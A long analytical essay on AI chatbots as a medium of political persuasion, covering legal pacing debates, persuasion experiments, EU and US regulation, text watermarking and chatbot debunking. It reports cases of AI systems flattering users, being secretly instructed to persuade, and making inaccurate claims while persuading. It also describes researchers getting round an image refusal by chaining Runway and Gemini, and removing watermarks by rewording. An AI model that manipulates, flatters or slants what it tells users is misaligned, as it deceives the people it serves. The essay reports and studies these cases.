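Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the claim that technology changes faster than law can respond. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects arguments for it. In the book's introduction, Andrew Askland gives the example of privacy rules, which often fail because companies' practices have changed since lawmakers wrote them. On Technology Liberation Front, a blog critical of regulation, *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) describes the gap as a useful constraint and calls it "the great equalizer" because it forces governments to rethink how they regulate.

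Other scholars doubt that speed is the main problem. *Does technology really outpace policy, and does it matter* (2023) sets out 12 arguments that technology outpaces policy and seven criticisms of that claim. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, objects to the popular image of a race between law and technology, which treats each as having a measurable position. She separates four problems that the image conflates. A new activity may need its own law, or it may be unclear how an existing rule applies to it. An existing rule may also cover too much or too little, or the reason for it may have disappeared.

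These distinctions help explain why some defenses arrived sooner than others. In 1967 the main question was whether the Fairness Doctrine covered cigarette commercials, and an agency could settle that by itself. In 1931 the Federal Trade Commission's law covered too little, and only Congress could extend it, which took seven years. The delay came from a dispute over which agency should have the power, not from advertising changing too fast for Congress to follow.

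Companies can also exaggerate a gap in the law. Leenes (2026) writes in *Regulating the new* that technology never develops in a regulatory vacuum, and that some gaps appear because people deliberately misdescribe the facts to influence the debate. Lawmakers who accept the description may write rules that suit the company or overlook rules they already have. The tobacco industry made a related argument in 1967, when it denied that a cheerful cigarette commercial expressed any view that needed an answer. The FCC disagreed, so it did not need a new law.

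### Speed and quality

The defense with the shortest lag also failed most badly. German officials kept the Nazis almost entirely off the radio before most households had a set, and state control then helped Hitler's government take over the stations. The American broadcasters' code stopped Coughlin quickly but also prevented labor unions from buying airtime. The 1971 ban on cigarette commercials also freed tobacco companies from most anti-smoking messages.

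Haste can add to these risks. Tworek notes that Germany passed the NetzDG swiftly before the 2017 election to show it was acting against social media companies. On the day the law came into force, a platform removed a post by Beatrix von Storch, a politician in the far-right AfD. The removal drew more attention to her message and helped her party present itself as a victim of censorship. Tworek also criticizes a planned EU rule that would have given platforms one hour to remove terrorist content. Each member state would have defined terrorism for itself, so an authoritarian government could have applied the rule to its opponents.

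Slow defenses can restrict speech as much as fast ones. The Roman Index took decades to arrive and still suppressed science along with theology. Independent newspapers also took decades to spread, but they silenced nobody. The 1967 cigarette ruling came quickly and restricted speech relatively little. It forced stations to carry messages they had not chosen, but tobacco companies could keep advertising.

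Tworek suggests requiring transparency before regulating content. She cites a 2019 French proposal for a regulator that would make the largest social media companies more open about how they work and give outside researchers access. A government could introduce such rules quickly and with less risk to speech, because they would give later governments information about the platforms but no new power to decide what people may say.

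## How persuasive is AI, and how does it differ from earlier media?

Researchers with access to a social network's data can see what its users post, but conversations with an AI chatbot are private, and no two are alike. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that a company trains on huge amounts of text and then trains further to hold conversations. Social scientists have tested many of these models to see how much they change people's political views. Experiments with paid participants found large effects, but the best study of everyday use found a very small one.

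### Experiments with persuasive chatbots

In most of the experiments, volunteers rate how much they agree with a political statement, chat with a model instructed to change their minds, and then rate the statement again. A control group chats about something unrelated.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than 91,000 conversations in which 19 models tried to persuade British adults on 707 political issues. The conversations lasted about nine minutes and moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message it wrote.

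Opinions of well-known candidates seem harder to change. In December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues published experiments on voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*, a conversation of about six minutes with an AI moved Americans' support in the 2024 presidential race by nearly four points out of 100. That is still a larger shift than campaign video advertisements usually produce.

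Chatbots can also change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models urge British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The chatbot versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. A campaign could therefore use AI to get its supporters to act without convincing any opponents.

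Some of the change in opinion lasts for weeks, but most of it disappears over a longer period. Between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and PsyPost reports that about a third of the effect on voters remained after several weeks. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 five to ten months after the conversations.

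### What makes a model more persuasive

The number of factual claims in a conversation is the strongest known predictor of how far it moves opinions. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, while those told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, the most of any strategy. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points.

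Telling a model to use facts does not always make it more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that this instruction slightly helped Anthropic's Claude but reduced the persuasive effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. Facts also matter less for getting people to act. In the petition experiments, the strategy that relied on facts about the issue produced the fewest signatures of the eight tested.

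Training a model specifically to persuade can make it much more persuasive. In one method, a second model predicted which of at least 12 draft replies would change the user's mind most, and the chatbot sent that reply. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, which matched a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Scale mattered less. The 2025 study predicts that a model trained with ten times as much computing power would gain only 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

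The evidence on personalization is mixed. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 Americans debated either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, job status and politics. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 81 percent higher than when they debated a human who lacked them. Without the details, GPT-4 did not clearly outperform humans.

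Salvi's result is imprecise, since the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 161 percent. It also comes from a formal debate in which people argued an assigned side. In the much larger British experiments, the average gain from three ways of personalizing messages was 0.4 points. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Personalization probably makes messages a little more persuasive, but much less than many people fear.

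More persuasive models tend to be less accurate. In the British experiments, 81 percent of the 466,769 fact-checked claims were rated accurate. But when researchers told GPT-4o to use facts, the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinions by 15.9 points, and about 30 percent of their claims were inaccurate.

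False claims do not seem to be more convincing than true ones. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its accuracy fell further but it persuaded no more people. The inaccuracy more likely arises because a model that has to produce many supporting facts runs out of good ones. Accuracy can also differ between political sides. In a commentary on the voter experiments, quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn of "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful."

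Readers are poor at noticing the errors. In the 2026 contest between AI and human experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relationship to whether people thought the persuader had lied. Accuracy alone would not solve the problem, because accurate claims can mislead by omission, as David Rand, who worked on both the voter study and the British experiments, points out in a statement on AIhub. The Institute for Propaganda Analysis called this tactic "card stacking" in 1937.

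### Human persuaders and campaign advertisements

To compare AI with skilled people, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They also held a tournament to find the most persuasive ordinary volunteers. The best performers could win £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues and had eight hours of paid preparation. The table shows the average change in opinion, on a 100-point scale, compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic.

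| Persuader | Change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary volunteers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practicing against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The AI won mainly because it wrote faster. It sent replies of about 294 words in less than a second, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made it write short messages at human speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This is stronger evidence that facts matter than a correlation would be, although the restrictions also changed the length and speed of the AI's messages.

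The contest also took place in text between strangers, which suits a language model better than a canvasser used to meeting people in person. Even when raising money for a charity their firm had worked with for years, canvassers increased the average donation from a £1 bonus by about 7 pence, compared with 21 pence for AI. When people got another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

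Campaign advertisements are a more practical comparison, because they are what campaigns now buy. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that a chatbot and a real advertisement were about equally persuasive. Newer models did better in the 2026 study, raising support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for an advertisement. But the advertisement lasted a minute at most, while the typical chatbot conversation contained more than 600 words from the AI alone, so the advertisement may have been more persuasive per minute of attention.

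### Why paid attention exaggerates the danger

People in these experiments were paid to read arguments, often on a subject they had not chosen. A voter at home can close the chat window, and may never start a political conversation with a chatbot. Volunteers may also differ from people who don't volunteer, as Science Media Centre Spain notes of the voter study.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested AI persuasion in more ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with features such as web search and voice, and 3,160 registered voters from three American states used it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users kept the normal chatbot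 for all eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Support for a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month changed by an estimated 1 percentage point with hidden persuasion and 21 points with the open conversation.

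Part of the reason is that few conversations gave the chatbot a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 percent of them, and 40 percent of the users it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. The share who saw a relevant argument was 51 percentage points higher with the secret instruction than without it. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 by 0.51, as in the persuasion rate formula, gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people reached. Low exposure therefore accounts for only a factor of two in a tenfold difference. The rest may be due to weaker messages, since the hidden arguments were usually short asides in conversations about something else. Some users had also read them weeks before the final survey.

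Even with this restrained approach, users were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found in an experiment with ChatGPT that suspecting bias can also make people less persuaded by the message. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully might persuade more people, but the bias would be easier to detect.

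The field experiment's design made persuasion easier in some ways. Velez and colleagues paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, added features that encouraged discussion of the economy, and picked an issue on which few Americans have firm views. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions and did not train it to persuade. A company could train a chatbot to persuade and keep using it for years.

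Hidden persuasion may be easier in shopping, because a customer who asks for a recommendation has already raised the subject. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations (2026)* measured how often about 2,000 people selected a sponsored book. The share ranged from 22 to 61 percent depending on the experimental condition, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance.

### The price of a persuaded voter

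Attracting attention is also the main expense for a campaign that uses AI openly. In 2025, Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements inviting people to talk to a chatbot and got 55 conversations. The advertising cost $3.63 per conversation, and generating the chatbot's replies cost about five cents. They estimated a cost of $74 per persuaded voter, assuming that the conversations had the same lasting effect as in their survey, 5 percentage points. The figure was $48 for people recruited through a paid survey website and $100 for a video advertisement.

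This comparison depends almost entirely on how much of the effect measured in a survey is assumed to survive in real life. The researchers asked 12 experts to estimate this for advertisements, and the median answer was 14 percent. They used the lowest answer, 1 percent, for advertisements and did not reduce the chatbot's effect. If 14 percent of the effect survived for both, an advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter and a chatbot between $340 and $530. More persuasive models would lower the chatbot's cost, but they would have to be many times more persuasive to match the advertisement's.

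Reaching many people was difficult too. Of 8,253 users who saw an advertisement offering $1 for a conversation, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Showing the same offer to half of all American adults would gain an estimated 57,000 votes. That could decide a close election, but only if the other side did nothing similar.

### Elections and influence operations

Sources cited by Hackenburg and colleagues report that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to exchange text messages with voters, but these reports do not show how many votes the technology changes. Voters seldom ask chatbots for political advice. In late September 2026, a few weeks before the American midterm elections, about 0.5 percent of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent included a request for a voting recommendation. Because the total number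 of conversations is very large, even a small share could include many voters.

*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed account of AI propaganda in real elections. It draws on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 national elections. In Taiwan, the researchers interviewed fact-checkers, journalists, officials and others who counter propaganda. In India, they also interviewed political consultants, influencers and advertisers who make it.

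Many interviewees had expected to see a large number of deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings or videos of real people) but saw relatively few. Much of the AI content in India was openly artificial, and a good deal of it praised a candidate instead of attacking one. Its creators wanted to persuade voters and often made the use of AI obvious to avoid lawsuits and damage to their reputations. A technology reporter there said the two main uses were contacting voters and making political jokes.

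AI was more useful for work that attracted less attention. It could translate a message into many languages, turn text into audio or video, and tailor content to narrow groups. It could also rewrite one message in many ways, so that the copies looked like the independent opinions of ordinary people. This makes it harder for platforms to find networks of fake accounts by searching for repeated text.

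Daepp and colleagues conclude that this efficiency poses a greater risk than realistic fakes. Their interviews are good evidence of what campaigners did and why, but they cannot measure the effect on voters. Fact-checkers also cannot describe operations they failed to notice, and fear of lawsuits restrains a local consultant more than a foreign government.

### Five differences from earlier media

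| Feature | Print | Radio | Mass advertising | Social media | AI chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per message | Paper and printing for each copy | High for a station, almost nothing per extra listener | About five cents per view for an online video | Free to post, though reaching people may cost money | About five cents per conversation, plus the cost of attracting the user |
| Two-way conversation | No | No | No | Yes, with other people | Yes, with many users at once |
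| Personalization | By publication | By station or program | By audience | By each user's data | A new message for each user |
| Visibility to outsiders | High | High | Mostly high | Partial | Low |
| Who controls the source | Many printers and publishers | License holders or the state | Anyone who can pay | Users write, and a few companies influence what spreads | A few companies run the main chatbots, but anyone can adapt a free model |

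It is well established that AI makes text cheap to produce. Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard (2025), in *Slopaganda*, argue that AI propaganda differs from older kinds in its scale, scope and speed, and they cite a newspaper company that was producing 3,000 local stories a week with AI. They suggest that large amounts of AI propaganda could make false claims more believable, because people tend to believe statements they have seen before. This is plausible, but they have no measurements of the effect.

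Researchers have also measured the benefit of conversation. Salespeople and canvassers have always been able to answer objections, but each can talk to only a few people at a time. AI removes that limit, at least for people willing to talk to it. Personalization is the difference where fears most exceed the evidence. Klincewicz and colleagues see individually targeted propaganda as qualitatively new, but they also think the panic over Cambridge Analytica, a firm that targeted voters with Facebook data, was unjustified.

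A New York radio announcer could correct Father Coughlin immediately after his 1938 speech because everyone had heard the same words. Nobody else hears a private conversation with a chatbot, but the harm this may cause is mostly conjecture. An instruction that affects millions of users is also hard to hide completely. In May 2025 X's chatbot, Grok, began to mention a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. People noticed quickly, and its maker, xAI, blamed an unauthorized change to its instructions. A subtler change might have lasted much longer.

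An AI company could slant what its assistant tells people who think it is neutral, much as Alfred Hugenberg's news agency slanted papers that considered themselves nonpartisan. Hackenburg and colleagues add that companies could gain power just by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Whether they could change an election this way is unknown, and the eight-week field experiment suggests that it would be difficult to do secretly. Freely available models create the opposite problem. With the right training, a small one can become about as persuasive as a leading company's model, so limits on the popular chatbots would not stop everyone from using AI to persuade.

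### When nobody intends to persuade

Chatbots can also influence people by accident. Companies train models partly on users' ratings, and people often prefer replies that agree with them, so a model can learn to flatter. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too agreeable.

Flattery falls outside the definition of a persuasive medium, because no group is trying to spread a belief. It is also hard to detect with the methods used for propaganda, because the persuasion rate counts people who were not already convinced, while flattery mainly strengthens what people already think. Suppose that a chatbot makes 500 left-wing users five points more left-wing and 500 right-wing users five points more right-wing. The average change is zero, although the two groups are now ten points further apart. Researchers would have to measure how far each person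 moved from their starting point, and compare that with the change in similar people who used a less agreeable chatbot.

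## Can defenses against AI persuasion be built in time?

By December 2026, governments and companies had built several kinds of defense against AI persuasion, but nobody had shown that any of the laws reduced it. Most of these defenses are new because the medium is new. A Pew survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found that about half of American adults use chatbots, up from a third in 2024. AI therefore reached the one-third threshold used to date the spread of radio, television and social media in the United States in 2024.

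| Measure | Start | Evidence that it reduces persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on harmful manipulation by AI | February 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | None |
| EU disclosure and labeling duties | August 2026, or December 2026 for marks on the output of older systems | None |
| US state laws on election deepfakes | 2019 in two states, 2024 or later in most | None |
| US state laws on companion chatbots | January 2026 in California, January 2027 in Oregon and Washington | None |
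| State consumer-protection suits against OpenAI | June and October 2026 | None |
| Chatbots' refusal to endorse false election claims | Found in tests in 2026 | Good results in tests, but no measurements of voters |

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, came into force in August 2024 and bans a few uses outright. One ban covers AI systems that influence people below the level of awareness or use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques." Under the Act's *Prohibited AI Practices*, this ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The company need not have intended to manipulate anyone, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains.

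This ban fits fraud better than politics. A chatbot that talks a user out of her savings clearly causes significant harm, but one that wins votes with false claims may not, because it is hard to show that a changed vote injured anyone.

The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, but regulators could enforce it only from August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (May 2026) records that most member states saw no need to change the list of bans and had too little practical experience to judge whether the bans worked.

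Another part of the act applies more directly to political persuasion. It classifies AI systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, so their makers will have to manage the risks and keep records. These duties were due to start in August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes an amending law that extended the deadlines and came into force on July 27, six days before the duties were due to start. They now start on December 2, 2027 for these systems.

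The disclosure duties did start on August 2, 2026. According to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026), a chatbot must tell users that they are not talking to a person. Publishers must label deepfakes, and they must label AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a human has reviewed it. AI systems must also mark their output in a form that software can read. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to add these marks. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

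If a company secretly told its chatbot to favor one party, these transparency rules would require it to disclose that users were talking to an AI, but not what the AI was trying to make them believe. Labels also may not make the message less persuasive. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. They told some that an AI had written it and others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. Almost everyone who saw a label believed it, yet the argument was about equally persuasive in all three groups.

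Enforcement has barely begun. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises companies with general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. National authorities have to enforce many of the other rules, but only eight member states had named a contact point by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

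### American state laws

Congress has passed no law on election deepfakes, so the rules differ by state. The Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026) reports that 31 states have such laws. California and Texas passed theirs in 2019, and most of the others did so in 2024 or later. Laws in 28 states require a disclosure, and in many of those states a fabricated advertisement can keep running if it carries a warning. Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibit some deepfakes even with a warning.

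Federal judges have blocked election deepfake laws in two states. In August 2025, one overturned a California law that would have made platforms remove reported deepfakes of candidates close to an election (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). In January 2026, another struck down Hawaii's law after the Babylon Bee, a satirical website, challenged it. She found that the law "restricts constitutionally protected political speech" (The Washington Times, 2026).

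That left 29 laws in effect before the November 2026 midterms, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026), which nevertheless calls AI-generated attack ads "rampant." States adopted the laws at different times, so researchers could compare campaigns in states that adopted them early with campaigns in states that adopted them late.

In *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, Amelia Powers Gardner and Bartlett Cleland (2026) object to laws that define a technology and then ban it. They argue that a dishonest campaign can get around a narrow definition by switching tools, while a broad definition may catch ordinary video editing. They would instead punish narrowly defined forms of election deception, whatever tool produced them.

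State chatbot laws mostly address harms other than persuasion, and their main concern is companion chatbots, which simulate an ongoing relationship with the user. According to Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026), 11 states had passed a chatbot law by June 2026. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that all of these laws require reminders that the user is talking to an AI, often every three hours, and that most protect minors from harms such as emotional manipulation. Most also exempt virtual assistants and other systems not meant for companionship, so they may not cover an assistant that answers a voter's questions about candidates.

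Some of these laws may not last long enough for anyone to measure their effect. President Trump warned states not to regulate AI, but *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026) reports that more and more states were doing so six months later. A draft Senate bill would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

Consumer law is older than laws written for AI and doesn't depend on a definition of AI. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions. OpenAI responds that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections." The suits could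 make companies more careful about flattery, which can strengthen a user's delusions. They are less likely to affect political persuasion, because consumer law mainly protects people as buyers.

### What the companies test and block

AI companies disagree about how seriously to treat persuasion. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework listed it among four dangers to assess before releasing a model, and in 2024 it rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion and a low risk for the other three. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list. It said it would rely instead on rules for the model's behavior, restrictions on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added "harmful manipulation" to the dangers it tracks that September. Both companies have also signed an EU code of practice that requires them to assess that risk.

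Outside tests have focused on false claims about elections. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, gave six chatbots claims based on the profiles and posts of election deniers. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that all six consistently declined to endorse the claims, although they got some details wrong. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that no model affirmed misleading claims more than 4 percent of the time, though two gave ambiguous answers in about a fifth of cases. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found similar results for falsehoods spread by foreign governments. AI summaries in search results did worse than chatbots but still rejected most of the claims.

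Every image, audio and video tool the Brennan Center tested made convincing fakes, such as a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Some refusals were easy to get around. When the researchers asked Runway, a video and image generator, for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, it substituted ordinary mail. They then gave the picture to Google's Gemini, which replaced the mail with ballots.

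Most chatbots also failed to recognize AI-generated images, including their own. In August 2026 a California law began requiring companies to attach information about an image's origin and to offer free detection tools, but chatbots failed again in a follow-up test. That test only involved asking chatbots, so the law may still help people who use the detection tools.

The Brennan Center repeated its image tests in October, and the results show how easily a company can change its own protections. By then, ChatGPT was answering requests for election fraud scenes with cartoons instead of realistic pictures. Gemini no longer used the visible watermark it added in the spring, and Meta's chatbot produced a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April.

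### How marks on AI content work

More than 180 organizations, including OpenAI, have signed an EU code on marking and labeling AI content. OpenAI marks images and audio with content credentials and watermarks. Content credentials are a signed record of a file's origin, which is lost if someone takes a screenshot. A watermark is a pattern hidden in the image or sound itself and is harder to remove. Anthropic has also explained how it will mark Claude's text, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026).

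Text is difficult to mark because it has so few places to hide a pattern. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next words into two equal groups, and the model slightly favors one of them. Someone with the key can count the favored words, g, in a text of n words and calculate

z = (g − n/2)/(0.5√n)

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count of favored words exceeds the half expected in ordinary text. If the watermark raises the share of favored words to 60 percent, a 1,000-word article contains 600 of them and z is 6.3, which would almost never happen by chance. A 50-word post contains 30, so z is only 1.4, and about one in ten ordinary posts of that length would contain at least 30.

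A watermark of this strength can therefore identify a long article but not most social media posts. A propagandist can also reword the text with a model that adds no watermark.

### Reasons to expect faster adaptation

Regulators already have laws they can apply to AI. On January 21, 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Eighteen days later, the FCC ruled that a 1991 law on artificial voices in phone calls covered AI-generated ones. It later fined the political consultant responsible $6 million, though a jury acquitted him of state criminal charges. The FCC had also applied an existing rule to a new case in 1967, when it extended the Fairness Doctrine to cigarette commercials.

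Alarm about AI also came early. California and Texas passed their first election deepfake laws five years before a third of Americans used chatbots. In the older American cases, from party newspapers to false news on social media, the alarm came at least seven years after the reach date. Much of the delay in those cases came before the alarm, so an early alarm could save years.

Early warnings can also be wrong. Simon and Altay conclude in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) that the large effects predicted for generative AI in the 2024 elections did not happen and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. If AI has changed few votes so far, even an excellent defense would have little measurable effect.

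The third advantage is that a few companies run the most widely used chatbots, and each can see how people use its product and change it for every user at once. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped an Iranian operation that used seven invented journalists. The operatives had used ChatGPT to write almost 100 fabricated stories for small and medium-sized news outlets, some of which published them. OpenAI found the operation, which editors had missed, only because the operatives had used its product.

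### Using AI to correct false beliefs

A chatbot that can mislead people by supplying many facts may also be able to correct their false beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested this in a 2024 study in *Science*. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they found convincing. A version of GPT-4 then tried to change their minds in a three-round conversation that took about eight minutes. A control group talked with it about an unrelated topic.

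Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. About a quarter of the believers no longer believed the theory after the conversation. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

The lasting effect is unusual, because most of the change chatbots produce in political opinions disappears within months. It may have lasted because the AI answered the particular evidence each person gave, so the old argument was no longer convincing when the person thought of it again.

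Later experiments support the finding and help explain it. When Costello, Pennycook and Rand varied the AI's instructions, the conversations stopped working if the AI could not use facts and evidence. Esther Boissin and colleagues told some of 955 participants that they were talking to a human expert, and the conversations worked about as well as when participants knew they were talking to an AI. Most of this work comes from overlapping groups of researchers, so replications by other groups would be valuable.

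AI can also help with prebunking. In August 2024, Mitchell Linegar and colleagues gave some of 4,293 registered voters AI-assisted articles about election rumors. Readers believed the rumors less, and the effect lasted at least a week. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment that tests chatbot conversations as well as articles.

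The same method can spread false beliefs. In 2026 Costello and colleagues reported three experiments in which 2,724 Americans talked with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. When the researchers told the AI to argue for the theory, it raised belief about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it. OpenAI's safeguards did little to prevent this, and participants rated the AI that promoted the theory more favorably than the one that argued against it.

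More encouragingly, a second conversation corrected the new false beliefs, and telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. A company that trained its chatbot to be accurate would therefore limit the harm while keeping most of the benefit.

The people in these studies were paid to take part, but a committed believer otherwise has little reason to look for a chatbot that will disagree. Commercial chatbots also differ in how strongly they push back. Correction probably works best where people already ask factual questions, and about four in ten American adults use chatbots to search for information.

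### How many models pass during one lag?

AI changes faster than any earlier medium did while people were adapting to it. American radio worked much the same way in 1940, when Coughlin left the air, as it had in 1930. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6.2 in November 2026, with at least five other numbered versions in between, an average of at least one new version every 2.5 months. The whole-number step from GPT-5 to GPT-6 took about 14 months.

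If m is the number of months between models, the number released during a lag of L years is

n = 12L/m

| Adaptation lag | Ends, counting from 2024 | New versions, one every 2.5 months | New whole-number generations, one every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2027 | About 14 | Between 2 and 3 |
| 10 years | 2034 | 48 | Between 8 and 9 |

The ten-year lag comes from Coughlin's broadcasts. A three-year lag would be shorter than any positive lag in the historical cases, but a defense designed for one model would still be about 14 versions out of date after three years. If releases come even faster, defenses would be more versions out of date after either lag.

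These counts may overstate the problem, because a new version is not necessarily much more persuasive than the last. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year. If each tenfold increase adds 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect, as the 2025 British experiments suggest, growth at that rate would add about one point a year, or about three points over a three-year lag and ten over a ten-year lag.

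The second figure is very uncertain. It assumes that companies could use about 3.4 million times as much computing power in 2034 as in 2024, and that the relationship still holds at that scale. Training methods could also raise the effect much sooner. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training had a larger gap in effect than three years' growth at this rate would produce.

Cheaper AI models would do little to lower the cost of persuading people through chatbot conversations. Epoch AI (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. But a campaign spends nearly all its money on finding people willing to talk, so a conversation would cost only about 1 percent less even if the chatbot's replies were free. Cheaper models would help more with fake accounts,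 which can post without anyone agreeing to a conversation.

### Models and conversations that regulators cannot see

Rules for the leading companies do not apply to models that people download and run themselves. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates from benchmark scores that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best closed one in early December. Nobody has measured the gap for persuasion, but it may be even smaller, because extra training made even a small free model about as persuasive as GPT-4o.

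Most people will probably keep using the main chatbots, so the companies that run them can still protect most users from accidents such as excessive flattery. Those companies can do little to protect people from a foreign government with its own copy of a model. But the government still has to reach an audience, usually through a social network, a news outlet or a telephone company, and defenders can look for its messages there.

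A company that slants its own chatbot poses a different problem because it controls the chokepoint. Outsiders can ask the same question many times and compare the answers, as the Brennan Center did. But they could miss a bias that appears only with certain users or late in a long conversation.

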